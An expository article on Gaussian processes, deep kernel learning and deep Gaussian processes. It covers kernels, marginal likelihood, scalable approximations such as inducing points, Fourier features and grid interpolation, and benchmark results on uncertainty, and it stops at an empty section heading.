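# Deep kernel learning and deep Gaussian processes: reliable uncertainty at the scale of modern deep learning

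## Gaussian processes and uncertainty over functions

Deep kernel learning and deep Gaussian processes are two families of machine-learning models that combine Gaussian processes with deep learning. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. After training, it gives a prediction and a variance for any new input, and with the usual modelling choices the variance grows as the input moves away from the data. A GP does not learn features, whereas a deep network learns its own representation of raw inputs such as pixels or text, which accounts for much of its accuracy. But ordinary training of a deep network produces a single function, without recording the other functions that would have fitted the data about as well. Can a model learn features as a deep network does and also provide a reliable distribution over functions, at the scale of ImageNet (about 1.2 million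 labelled photographs in 1,000 classes) or of a language model?

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a classifier with 95% confidence in a wrong class gives false assurance, whereas a high reported uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts on the answer.

### The prior, the data and the posterior

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define a GP through finite sets of inputs. Pick any inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the function's values there, $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$, have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ fix that distribution completely. The kernel gives the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs. The textbook's running example is the squared-exponential kernel, which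 other authors call the RBF kernel:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The lengthscale $\ell$ is roughly how far one must move in input space before the function can change much. The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far the function tends to deviate from its mean. Each observation $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$ includes noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma_n^2$.

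Now take training inputs $X$ with outputs $\mathbf{y}$, and test inputs $X_*$. Write $K$ for the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Conditioning the joint Gaussian on the observed outputs gives another Gaussian, with

$$\text{mean} = K(X_*,X)\,[K+\sigma_n^2 I]^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

$$\text{covariance} = K(X_*,X_*) - K(X_*,X)\,[K+\sigma_n^2 I]^{-1}K(X,X_*)$$

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the training outputs. The posterior covariance is the prior covariance minus the reduction in uncertainty due to the data. Its diagonal entries are the variances at each test input, and its off-diagonal entries describe how errors at different inputs covary.

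Two training points are enough to do this by hand. Put them at $x=0$ and $x=1$ with outputs 1 and 0.5, and set $\ell=1$, $\sigma_f^2=1$ and $\sigma_n^2=0.1$. The kernel value between the two points is $\exp(-0.5)=0.607$, so

$$\begin{bmatrix}1.1 & 0.607\\ 0.607 & 1.1\end{bmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix}1.306 & -0.720\\ -0.720 & 1.306\end{bmatrix}$$

A test input halfway between them, at $x=0.5$, has a kernel value of $\exp(-0.125)=0.8825$ with each. Multiplying these values by the inverse gives each training output a weight of 0.5171. The mean is $0.5171 \times 1.5 = 0.776$, and the variance is $1 - 2 \times 0.8825 \times 0.5171 = 0.087$. The same steps for two inputs further out give the rest of the table.

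| Test input | Kernel values with the training points | Mean of $f$ | Variance of $f$ | Variance of a new measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8825, 0.8825 | 0.776 | 0.087 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.135, 0.607 | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.714 |
| 4 | 0.0003, 0.011 | −0.0004 | 0.9998 | 1.0998 |

At $x=4$ the kernel values are almost zero, so the data have almost no effect and the prediction is essentially the prior, with mean zero and variance one.

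The variance does not depend on the outputs 1 and 0.5. If they had been 1 and −1, the two variance columns would be the same. Rasmussen and Williams note that this is a general property of the Gaussian distribution. The drawback is that, with the settings held fixed, the error bars are only as good as the kernel's measure of similarity, and surprising outputs cannot widen them.

### Setting the kernel from the data

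The outputs do have a say in the settings themselves. The usual method is to choose $\ell$, $\sigma_f^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ to maximize the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training outputs averaged over the prior. For GP regression its logarithm has a closed form:

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}|X) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{y}^\top[K+\sigma_n^2 I]^{-1}\mathbf{y} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log|K+\sigma_n^2 I| \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

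The first term measures fit, and is high when the outputs look like an ordinary draw from the prior and low when the kernel makes them improbable. The second term does not depend on the outputs. The determinant measures the volume of output patterns over which the prior spreads its probability, so this term is higher when the kernel concentrates probability on fewer patterns. According to lecture notes from Columbia University, the log-determinant term rises and the fit term falls as the lengthscale grows.

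The two-point example below shows the trade-off. It gives both terms, without the constant, for three lengthscales, first with outputs 1 and 0.5 and then with outputs 1 and −1.

| Lengthscale | Log-determinant term | Fit (1, 0.5) | Sum (1, 0.5) | Fit (1, −1) | Sum (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.095 | −0.568 | −0.663 | −0.909 | −1.004 |
| 1 | 0.086 | −0.456 | −0.370 | −2.026 | −1.941 |
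| 3 | 0.577 | −0.681 | −0.103 | −6.492 | −5.914 |

For similar outputs the longest of the three lengthscales scores best. For opposite outputs the shortest does, and by a wide margin, because a function that varies slowly can hardly get from 1 to −1 in one unit. (For the similar outputs the fit term improves a little before it falls, so the Columbia rule is a tendency and not a law.)

The marginal likelihood does not automatically favour very short or very long lengthscales. *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (Rasmussen, 2022) plots a fit with a very short lengthscale that passes almost exactly through the data, yet the marginal likelihood does not favour it. A very long lengthscale drives the determinant towards zero. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that if only the determinant mattered, fitted GPs would look almost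 like straight lines. In practice they do not, because the fit term counteracts this. The two terms balance in this way when there are two or three settings to choose, but researchers disagree about how well the balance holds once the kernel contains a whole neural network.

### Missing data and noise

Rasmussen and Williams also show that the same data can yield very different noise estimates depending on the lengthscale. They generated data from a GP with a lengthscale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the lengthscale at other values and refitted the remaining settings. With a lengthscale of 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005 and the fitted function followed every wiggle in the data. With a lengthscale of 3, the noise rose to 0.89 and the function became a slowly varying curve through widely scattered points. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the original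 settings.

A GP's predictive variance has two parts. The variance of $f$ is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. The noise variance, which many authors call aleatoric uncertainty, stays the same however much data arrive. In the worked example, a new measurement at $x=0.5$ has a variance of 0.187, of which 0.087 is epistemic and 0.1 is noise. Ten more measurements at that point would cut the epistemic part to about 0.009 and leave the noise variance unchanged.

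The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model as well as the world. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, gives the simplest reason, which is that measuring an additional feature of each input can make some of what looked like irreducible noise predictable. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly treat the split as a modelling convention. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, are more critical, finding that researchers use "epistemic" for densities, information gains and variances, which are different quantities. They also object to the common assumption that epistemic uncertainty necessarily rises with distance from the training data. In the worked example, the variance does rise with distance, but only because the squared-exponential kernel decays with distance. A different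 prior would give different behaviour, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the prior suits the problem.

### Weights and functions

Bayesian work on neural networks usually starts from a distribution over weights, which induces a distribution over functions. Wilson's lecture *Gaussian Processes* (2026) begins with the straight line $f(x) = w_0 + w_1 x$, where both weights are independent standard Gaussians. The values of $f$ at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, so the random line is a Gaussian process (GP) with kernel $k(x,x') = 1 + xx'$. More generally, if $f(x) = \phi(x)^\top w$ for any fixed features $\phi(x)$ and Gaussian weights with covariance $\Sigma$, then $f$ is a GP with kernel $\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x')$, and inference over weights gives the same predictions as inference over functions. The squared-exponential kernel corresponds to infinitely many features. Wilson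 derives it by placing Gaussian bumps along the input axis, giving each a random weight, and letting the gaps between them shrink to zero.

However, finite and infinite feature sets give very different uncertainty. Two noise-free observations at different inputs determine a straight line, so the variance is then zero everywhere, whereas under a squared-exponential kernel it would return to its prior value far from the observations. In general, $N$ well-placed noise-free observations remove all uncertainty from a model with $N$ features. A network's last hidden layer is also a finite set of features, so a Gaussian distribution over its output weights is formally a GP but may lack the growing uncertainty away from the data that makes GPs attractive.

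The link between weights and functions is even weaker in the deeper layers, where many settings of the weights can produce the same function. A broad distribution over weights may therefore correspond to a narrow one over functions. Bickford Smith and colleagues make this point in terms of entropy. The map from parameters to predictions is typically not invertible, so uncertainty about parameters does not necessarily indicate how much predictive uncertainty new data would remove. Wilson concludes that what matters is how the weights combine with the functional form, and that ideally one would do inference directly on functions.

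### Why a fixed kernel is not enough

A plain GP does very well on some problems. Rasmussen and Williams trained one to predict a torque in a robot arm from 21 numbers: the positions, velocities and accelerations of seven joints. Its squared error was 1.1% of the variance of the targets, compared with 7.5% for linear regression and 4.0% for a competing non-linear method. But engineers had chosen inputs that were already meaningful, in that similar joint states require similar torques.

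The squared-exponential kernel is a poor measure of similarity for raw pixels and tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads). Shifting a detailed photograph by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel value, so the kernel puts the two images far apart. Text has a similar problem if each word is encoded as a vector with a single 1 in the position for that word. "The film was great" and "the film was bad" are then equally far from "the film was good", because each differs from it in one word. No lengthscale can bring one closer than the other, since changing it stretches or shrinks all distances together. *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes this as a fixed notion of similarity in input space. Fitting the marginal likelihood only tunes that notion and never builds a new one. Wilson recalls in his lecture that David MacKay asked in 1998, "Have we thrown the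 baby out with the bathwater?", when questioning how GPs could possibly replace neural networks.

The resulting loss of accuracy can be measured on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small images in ten classes. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) put the error of an RBF kernel on raw pixels at around 40%. A kernel that mimics an infinitely wide convolutional network lowers it to around 10%. That kernel includes the architecture's assumptions about images, but training does not change it. Adlam and colleagues reached 91.2% accuracy by expanding the training set twentyfold with altered copies of the images. Their best accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with images of 64 by 64 pixels, was 44.7%.

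A good hand-built similarity achieves fairly high accuracy on small images, but then the accuracy stops improving. *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2024) discusses the hypothesis that this is because representation learning is missing. Its deep kernel machines have no weights or features in the usual sense, but they learn the matrix of similarities between examples at each layer. They reached 94.5% on CIFAR-10, close to the 95% or so of standard convolutional networks. The result supports the hypothesis but doesn't isolate the effect of representation learning, since an earlier version that also learned its similarities reached only 92.7%, and the rest of the gain came from added noise and longer training. Each learned similarity matrix is also a single estimate with no distribution around it, so the models don't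 capture uncertainty about the representation.

### Two hybrids

Deep kernel learning (DKL), which Wilson, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies a standard kernel to the outputs of a neural network. The network $\psi$, called the feature extractor, maps each input to a vector, and the kernel compares these vectors. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (2026) writes the resulting kernel as $k(\psi(x), \psi(x'))$. All the formulas above still apply once features replace inputs. A deep Gaussian process (deep GP), which Andreas Damianou and Neil Lawrence proposed in 2013, composes GPs instead of using a neural network, so the random function drawn at one layer supplies the inputs to the next. *Deep Gaussian processes* (Teckentrup, 2025) motivates this construction by noting that kernels like the squared-exponential, which depend only on the difference between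 two inputs, produce functions that behave the same way everywhere. A photograph with sharp edges and flat patches needs a short lengthscale near the edges and a long one in the flat patches. An earlier layer can provide this by stretching some regions of the input and squeezing others.

Each hybrid's flexibility has a drawback. In standard DKL the trained network is one fixed function, so the posterior contains no uncertainty about the features themselves. Gillis and Trappenberg raise the same objection to methods that confine uncertainty to a network's last layer. The kernel in DKL also measures distance between features rather than inputs. Suppose a network left the inputs between 0 and 1 in the worked example unchanged but mapped $x=4$ to the same feature as $x=0.5$. The variance at $x=4$ would drop from 0.9998 to 0.087, even though the GP formula is applied correctly. A deep GP carries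 uncertainty through every layer, but a composition of GPs is generally not Gaussian, and its posterior has no closed form.

### What would count as success

Three measures recur in the evidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) averages the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether uncertainty separates inputs unlike the training data from ordinary ones. Its usual score is AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The usual baseline for all three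 measures is the deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks (commonly five) that start from different random weights. It is simple and performs well, but its compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of networks.

Calibration alone is a weak test. A classifier that ignored its input and gave each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10% would have an ECE of zero. A developer can also rescale an ordinary network's confidence with one number fitted on held-out data, which often lowers ECE on familiar inputs but adds no information about what the network has not learned. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that calibration on familiar data is a poor predictor of behaviour under changed conditions.

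One of these hybrids has therefore scaled with its uncertainty intact only if it meets three conditions. First, its accuracy must be competitive with that of an ordinary network of similar size and training, since learned features were the reason for moving beyond the plain GP. Second, its approximation must preserve the GP's behaviour, above all the return of the variance to the prior away from the data. Any large model needs an approximation because exact GP inference takes time that grows with the cube of the number of training points. Third, besides being calibrated on familiar data, its uncertainty must pass tests on corrupted or shifted inputs, on unfamiliar inputs, and on joint predictions for several inputs. A GP with an RBF kernel on CIFAR-10 pixels fails the first condition because it misclassifies about four images in ten, even though it fully keeps the GP's behaviour. A well-calibrated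 ordinary network is accurate enough but fails the second, since it has no distribution over functions to preserve.

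## Approximations that make a Gaussian process layer affordable

An exact GP on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images needs a kernel value for every pair of images, about 1.6 trillion values in total, or 6.6 terabytes at four bytes each. The usual way to solve the GP equations is the Cholesky decomposition, which factors the kernel matrix into a triangular matrix times its transpose. This takes about $n^3/3$ operations, here $7\times10^{17}$. A large computing cluster could do this once, but a GP on top of a network that is still training would need it repeatedly, because every update to the network's weights moves the features and changes nearly every kernel value. With batches of 256 images, one pass through ImageNet takes about 5,000 updates.

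### Exact inference on millions of points

For a long time exact GPs were limited to around ten thousand points. Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points*, passed a million with eight GPUs. A Cholesky decomposition would need a terabyte of memory at 500,000 points, so they used conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of the kernel matrix with vectors. Their program computes a block of rows, multiplies it and discards it, so memory grows with $n$ instead of $n^2$. Training on a million points took a few days, or under two hours with a better starting guess for the kernel settings. The exact GPs often had less than half the error of popular approximations, so approximating loses accuracy even with a simple kernel.

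*gp2Scale* (Noack, Risser and colleagues, 2025) used Gaussian processes on more than ten million points. Its kernels are exactly zero for most pairs of inputs, so the kernel matrix is sparse and takes much less memory to store and much less computation to solve.

Neither result carries over easily to a GP layer in an image classifier, because both concern regression with far fewer kernel settings than a network has weights. *Inverse-Free Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Cortinovis, Aitchison and colleagues, 2026) points out that conjugate-gradient methods work only for Gaussian noise and use the full dataset at each step. Class labels do not have Gaussian noise, and a network trains on small batches.

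### Inducing points

The most common approximation summarizes the training set by the function's values at $M$ learned locations $Z$, called inducing points, where $M$ is much smaller than $n$. Write $\mathbf{u} = f(Z)$ for these values. The prior fixes how every other function value depends on $\mathbf{u}$, so a distribution over $\mathbf{u}$ is enough to predict anywhere. The sparse variational GP (SVGP) uses a Gaussian, $q(\mathbf{u}) = \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{m}, S)$, and learns $\mathbf{m}$, $S$ and $Z$ by gradient steps together with the kernel settings. At a test input $x_*$ it predicts

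$$\text{mean} = \mathbf{k}_{*u}K_{uu}^{-1}\mathbf{m}$$

$$\text{variance} = k_{**} - \mathbf{k}_{*u}K_{uu}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_{u*} + \mathbf{k}_{*u}K_{uu}^{-1}SK_{uu}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_{u*}$$

Here $K_{uu}$ holds the kernel values between inducing points, and $\mathbf{k}_{*u}$ those between $x_*$ and the inducing points. The first two variance terms give the uncertainty that would remain if one knew $\mathbf{u}$ exactly. The last term adds the uncertainty about $\mathbf{u}$.

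Training maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable lower bound on the log marginal likelihood:

$$\text{ELBO} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(y_i \mid f(x_i))\right] - \text{KL}\left[q(\mathbf{u})\,\|\,p(\mathbf{u})\right]$$

The first term is a sum over training points, and it is high when the model gives the training outputs high probability. The second term is a penalty that grows as $q(\mathbf{u})$ moves away from the prior. Because the first term is a sum, a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. *Gaussian Processes for Big Data* (2013), by Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence, used this to train GPs on millions of points. A step with batch size $B$ takes on the order of $BM^2 + M^3$ operations, regardless of the size of the dataset. With $B=256$ and $M=1{,}000$, that is a little over a billion operations, most of them for the Cholesky decomposition of $K_{uu}$.

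The two-point example from the previous section shows the effect of using too few inducing points. Suppose a single inducing point at $x=0.5$ has to summarize the observations at 0 and 1. With the other settings unchanged, the $q(\mathbf{u})$ that maximizes the ELBO has mean 0.799 and variance 0.060.

| Test input | Exact mean | Exact variance | Mean, one inducing point | Variance, one inducing point |
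|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.776 | 0.087 | 0.799 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.259 | 0.901 |
| 4 | −0.0004 | 0.9998 | 0.002 | 1.000 |

The approximation is overconfident at 0.5 and too uncertain at 2, because it loses information from the nearby observation at 1. Placing two inducing points on the two training inputs would recover the exact answer.

### Random Fourier features

A different approach replaces the kernel with a finite list of random cosines. For a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1, draw a matrix $W$ of standard Gaussian entries and a vector $b$ of uniform numbers between 0 and $2\pi$, then fix both and compute $D$ features:

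$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wx + b)$$

The inner product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ equals $k(x,x')$ when averaged over the random draws. For kernels that depend only on the difference between inputs, *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors using Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives the general rule of drawing the frequencies from the kernel's normalized spectrum.

The GP then becomes Bayesian linear regression, $f(x) = \phi(x)^\top\beta$, with a standard Gaussian prior on the $D$ weights $\beta$. For Gaussian noise, the posterior covariance of the weights and the variance of a prediction are

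$$\Sigma = \left(I + \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad \text{variance} = \phi(x_*)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x_*)$$

Computing $\Sigma$ takes one pass through the data to build the sum, then a single matrix inversion. The inversion takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features, according to the thesis *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024). With 1,024 features, $\Sigma$ has about a million entries and takes 4 megabytes, compared with 6.6 terabytes for the exact kernel matrix. The rest of the network can train as usual, because the cosines are another layer with frozen weights.

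### Interpolation on a grid

Wilson and Nickisch (2015), in *Kernel Interpolation for Scalable Structured Gaussian Processes (KISS-GP)*, kept inducing points but put them on a regular grid. Their method computes the kernel only between grid points and interpolates all other values. *Deep Bayesian Gaussian Processes for Uncertainty Estimation in Electronic Health Records* (2020) gives the simplest version, in which an input's kernel value is a weighted average of the values at its two nearest grid points. With grid points every 0.5, the kernel value between $x=0.25$ and the grid point at 1 is approximated by the average of the values at 0 and 0.5, which are 0.607 and 0.882. This gives 0.745, while the true value is 0.755. KISS-GP uses cubic interpolation, which is more accurate.

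The full kernel matrix is then approximately $W_g K_{UU} W_g^\top$, where each row of $W_g$ has only a few nonzero weights. On a one-dimensional grid, $K_{UU}$ repeats the same values along each diagonal, so its first row determines the rest. In several dimensions, it can factor into one small matrix per dimension. Together, the sparse weights and the structure of $K_{UU}$ reduce time and storage to order $n$. *Thoughts on Massively Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes ordinary inducing-point methods as interpolation too, but with every inducing point contributing to every input.

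A full grid is infeasible for the output of a large network, since ten grid points along each of 128 features would make $10^{128}$ in all. The usual remedy is an additive model, which uses a separate one-dimensional GP for each feature and sums their outputs. However, this model may give a new combination of familiar feature values no extra variance. For example, if $f$ is an additive function of two features, noise-free observations at (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) determine its value at (1,1) exactly, because $f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0) - f(0,0)$.

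### Uncertainty far from the data

In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) compared an exact GP with two of these approximations, Fourier features and a variational GP, on a one-dimensional regression problem. They were testing the output layer of their spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which uses Fourier features on top of a network with bounded layer weights. The training points formed two clusters. Away from them, the exact GP returned to a mean of zero and a high variance. The Fourier version did nearly the same but with periodic ripples. The variational GP's mean stayed negative between the clusters and at both ends of the range instead of returning to the prior.

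The trouble with the variational result arises where inducing points lie in regions without data and the fitted $q(\mathbf{u})$ is wrong there. It does not follow from the SVGP equations alone, because far from every inducing point $\mathbf{k}_{*u}$ is almost zero and the prediction must return to the prior, as it does at $x=4$ in the table above. Liu and colleagues accept that newer variational methods may fix the problem, and say they did not intend the comparison to show that Fourier features are better.

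The ripples come from the cosines, which never decay. With 1,024 features, two inputs whose true kernel value is zero typically get a value of about 0.03 or −0.03. Each error is small, but errors from many training points add up. *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces* (2017) calls the result variance starvation. In its one-dimensional example with 1,000 Fourier features, the error bars are reasonable after 100 observations and far too small after 1,000. *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020) reports visible errors away from the data with 2,000 features and 1,000 observations. It attributes them to using cosines, which suit a prior that behaves the same way everywhere, to represent a posterior that does not.

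With 1,024 features, ImageNet has about 1,250 training images per feature. If the images' feature vectors were spread evenly over all 1,024 directions and the noise variance were 0.1, the variance would drop to about 0.00008 of its prior value at every input, even those far from the training data. In practice, images of one class cluster together and leave some directions almost unused, so the variance that remains has to be measured on the trained network.

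Adding random features improves the approximation, but slowly for some kernels. In a small regression problem from *Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes* (2016), 100 random features still fail to reproduce the full GP, while 100 features chosen by a variational method match it to numerical precision. The kernel in this example has a heavy-tailed spectrum, and the approximation improves faster for smoother kernels.

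### Classification needs a second approximation

All the closed forms so far assume Gaussian noise. A classifier converts its outputs, called logits, into class probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the posterior non-Gaussian. An SVGP still uses a Gaussian $q(\mathbf{u})$ and estimates the expected log-probability of each label in the ELBO by sampling or numerical integration. Maximising the ELBO fits the mean and covariance of $q(\mathbf{u})$ together.

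SNGP uses a Laplace approximation, which is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights with a covariance taken from the curvature of the loss there. For two classes the posterior covariance is

$$\Sigma = \left(I + \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top\right)^{-1}$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training example $i$. Each example's effect now depends on how confident the model is. An example with $p_i = 0.5$ has a weight of 0.25, and one with $p_i=0.999$ has a weight of 0.001, so it takes 250 confident examples to reduce the variance as much as one borderline example. This slows variance starvation. It also means that a network that has become overconfident on its training set will report more variance near that set than it should.

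The Laplace version is easier to add to an existing system because training stays the same and the covariance needs only one extra pass. Liu and colleagues add that it becomes exact as data accumulate, but that guarantee applies to the model with 1,024 features, not the GP it replaces. The variational version takes more computation to train, but its ELBO can guide the choice of kernel settings. Both assume a Gaussian posterior. Wild, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Near-Optimal Approximations for Bayesian Inference in Function Space* that this is often too restrictive for an SVGP, and that the approximation is only really appropriate when the true posterior is close to a GP.

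Either way, the last step is to average the class probabilities over the Gaussian uncertainty in the logits. One can draw samples, which takes little compute because only the last layer is random, or divide the logits by $\sqrt{1+\lambda v}$, where $v$ is the variance and $\lambda$ is usually $\pi/8$. In a two-class problem with a logit of 3, the probability is 0.95 at a variance of 0, 0.93 at 1 and 0.79 at 10.

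### One covariance for all classes

A classifier has one logit per class, so the compute and memory it needs grow with the number of classes. The next table gives the number of covariance entries for a layer with 1,024 features. The last row is for a language model that predicts the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000.

| Outputs | Full joint covariance | One matrix per output | One shared matrix |
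|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 10,000 trillion | 100 billion | 1 million |

For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the full joint covariance is nearly as large as the exact kernel matrix that the approximation was supposed to avoid. Storing a separate matrix for each class takes 4.2 gigabytes in total, which is feasible, but the same approach takes about 420 gigabytes for the vocabulary.

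Liu and colleagues therefore use one shared matrix for ImageNet and other tasks with many classes. In regression, sharing the matrix would lose nothing if all outputs had the same kernel and noise, because the variance does not depend on the observed values. In classification it is an approximation, because each class $k$ should weight example $i$ by its own $p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})$. The shared matrix uses $p_i^*(1-p_i^*)$ for every class, where $p_i^*$ is the largest class probability. This gives a lower bound on the class covariances, not the upper bound Liu and colleagues describe, because the shared weight is never smaller than a class's own weight and larger weights mean less variance. Suppose the model gives an image's top class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others. The shared weight is then 0.09, about 900 times the correct weight for each of the other classes.

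A shared matrix still describes how errors at different inputs covary, but it cannot represent that the model is more uncertain about some classes than others, or that errors in the logits of two similar classes are correlated. It also cannot change which class ranks first under the scaling formula above, because every logit shrinks by the same factor.

Cortinovis and colleagues made a similar simplification in a variational classifier for handwritten digits, sharing one covariance term across the ten classes. Sharing left the error at about 1.95% with a standard kernel, but raised it from 1.31% to 1.53% with a kernel designed for images. They attribute the increase to the less flexible posterior.

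### Faster layers in 2026

Cortinovis and colleagues remove the Cholesky decomposition from SVGP training. GPUs are fastest at large matrix multiplications in low precision, whereas a Cholesky decomposition is largely sequential and needs high precision. Their method keeps an extra $M\times M$ matrix that approximates the required inverse, and updates it with a few multiplications before each ordinary training step. On two regression datasets of 16,599 and 40,000 points, with 1,000 to 4,000 inducing points, training ran up to 1.4 times faster than the standard SVGP and up to 2.5 times faster than a more closely related method. Accuracy was similar or better except with 1,000 inducing points on the larger dataset. Computation still grows with the cube of $M$, so the speedup is only a constant factor. It also depends on careful tuning, which they did not attempt for image models.

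*SIKA-GP* (Zhao, Tuo and Tian, 2026) makes computation grow more slowly with the number of inducing points. It uses an additive model with a Laplace kernel, $\exp(-\theta|x-x'|)$, on each feature, and places $M = 2^L+1$ inducing points on a regular grid between 0 and 1. For this kernel, one can rewrite the inducing-point approximation exactly using basis functions, most of which are zero at any given input. Two functions cover the whole interval and each of the $L$ finer levels adds one active function, so an input uses $L+2$ functions, which is 9 for 129 inducing points and 12 for 1,025.

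They tested it as the output layer of residual networks (ResNets), a standard design for images. In the table, SVDKL is an earlier variational form of deep kernel learning, and DAK is the additive model without the sparse approximation.

| Dataset | Output layer | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Training time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVDKL | 94.28% | 4.10% | 0.26 | 46.9 s |
| CIFAR-10 | DAK | 94.53% | 4.34% | 0.28 | 35.0 s |
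| CIFAR-10 | SIKA-GP | 94.78% | 4.06% | 0.27 | 17.3 s |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 75.28% | 8.72% | 1.03 | 8.8 s |
| CIFAR-100 | DAK | 76.61% | 5.55% | 1.23 | 102.6 s |
| CIFAR-100 | SIKA-GP | 76.94% | 4.31% | 1.25 | 36.3 s |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained network | SVDKL | 76.28% | 3.69% | 0.96 | 41.7 s |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained network | SIKA-GP | 76.61% | 3.45% | 0.94 | 20.1 s |

SIKA-GP is clearly faster than other GP layers, but on CIFAR-100 it still takes about four times as long per epoch as the ordinary network. The differences in accuracy between the GP layers are mostly within the variation across three runs. When trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, SIKA-GP halves the ordinary network's calibration error but has a worse NLL (1.25 against 1.03). Only the version that starts from a pretrained network improves both measures.

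The speed also depends on three restrictions. The posterior treats all weights as independent, which discards most of the correlations a full covariance would hold. The Laplace kernel lowered accuracy somewhat on CIFAR-100, where a squared-exponential kernel in the slower DAK layer reached 77.43%. The method also rescales every feature to lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far an unfamiliar input can be from the training data when it reaches the kernel.

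When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of inducing points from 5 to 1,025 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 94.56% to 94.78% and ECE fell from 4.17% to 4.06%. The network can evidently learn features that let even a very coarse GP classify familiar images well.

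## Training a network and a Gaussian process together

In deep kernel learning (DKL), the objective that fits the GP can also train the network beneath it. Write $g$ for the feature extractor, $w$ for its weights and $v = g(x)$ for the feature vector of an input. With a squared-exponential base kernel, the deep kernel is

$$k_w(x,x') = k(g(x),g(x')) = \sigma_f^2\exp\left(-\frac{\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

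Formally, this is an ordinary kernel with the network's weights as additional settings. But a plain GP of this kind has three settings, while ResNet-18, a small image network, has about 11 million weights.

### One training step

In regression with an exact GP, each step passes all $n$ training inputs through the network. The program fills the kernel matrix $K$ from the resulting features and solves for $\boldsymbol{\alpha} = [K+\sigma_n^2I]^{-1}\mathbf{y}$, which gives both the log marginal likelihood and its gradient. For the feature vector of example $i$ the gradient is

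$$\frac{\partial \log p(\mathbf{y})}{\partial v_i} = \sum_{j} c_{ij}\,\frac{v_j - v_i}{\ell^2}, \qquad c_{ij} = k_{ij}\left(\alpha_i\alpha_j - \left[(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\right]_{ij}\right)$$

The two feature vectors move together when $c_{ij}$ is positive and apart when it is negative. Backpropagation then converts these movements into weight changes, and the same step adjusts $\ell$, $\sigma_f^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$.

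The step lets a deep kernel learn similarity from the targets. In the earlier examples, the two training points are at 0 and 1. If the network starts by leaving inputs unchanged and the outputs are 1 and 0.5, $c_{12}$ is 0.40, so the step pulls the features together. With outputs 1 and −1, $c_{12}$ is −2.05, so the step pushes them apart about five times as strongly.

For classification or large datasets, the variational form of DKL (SVDKL) replaces the marginal likelihood with the ELBO. Each training step draws a batch of $B$ examples, computes their features, and evaluates the kernel between these features and $M$ inducing points in feature space. It then estimates the ELBO as for any SVGP and backpropagates to update the network weights, kernel settings, inducing points and distribution $q(\mathbf{u})$ together. Training examples now interact only through the inducing points.

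### From pretrained features to joint training

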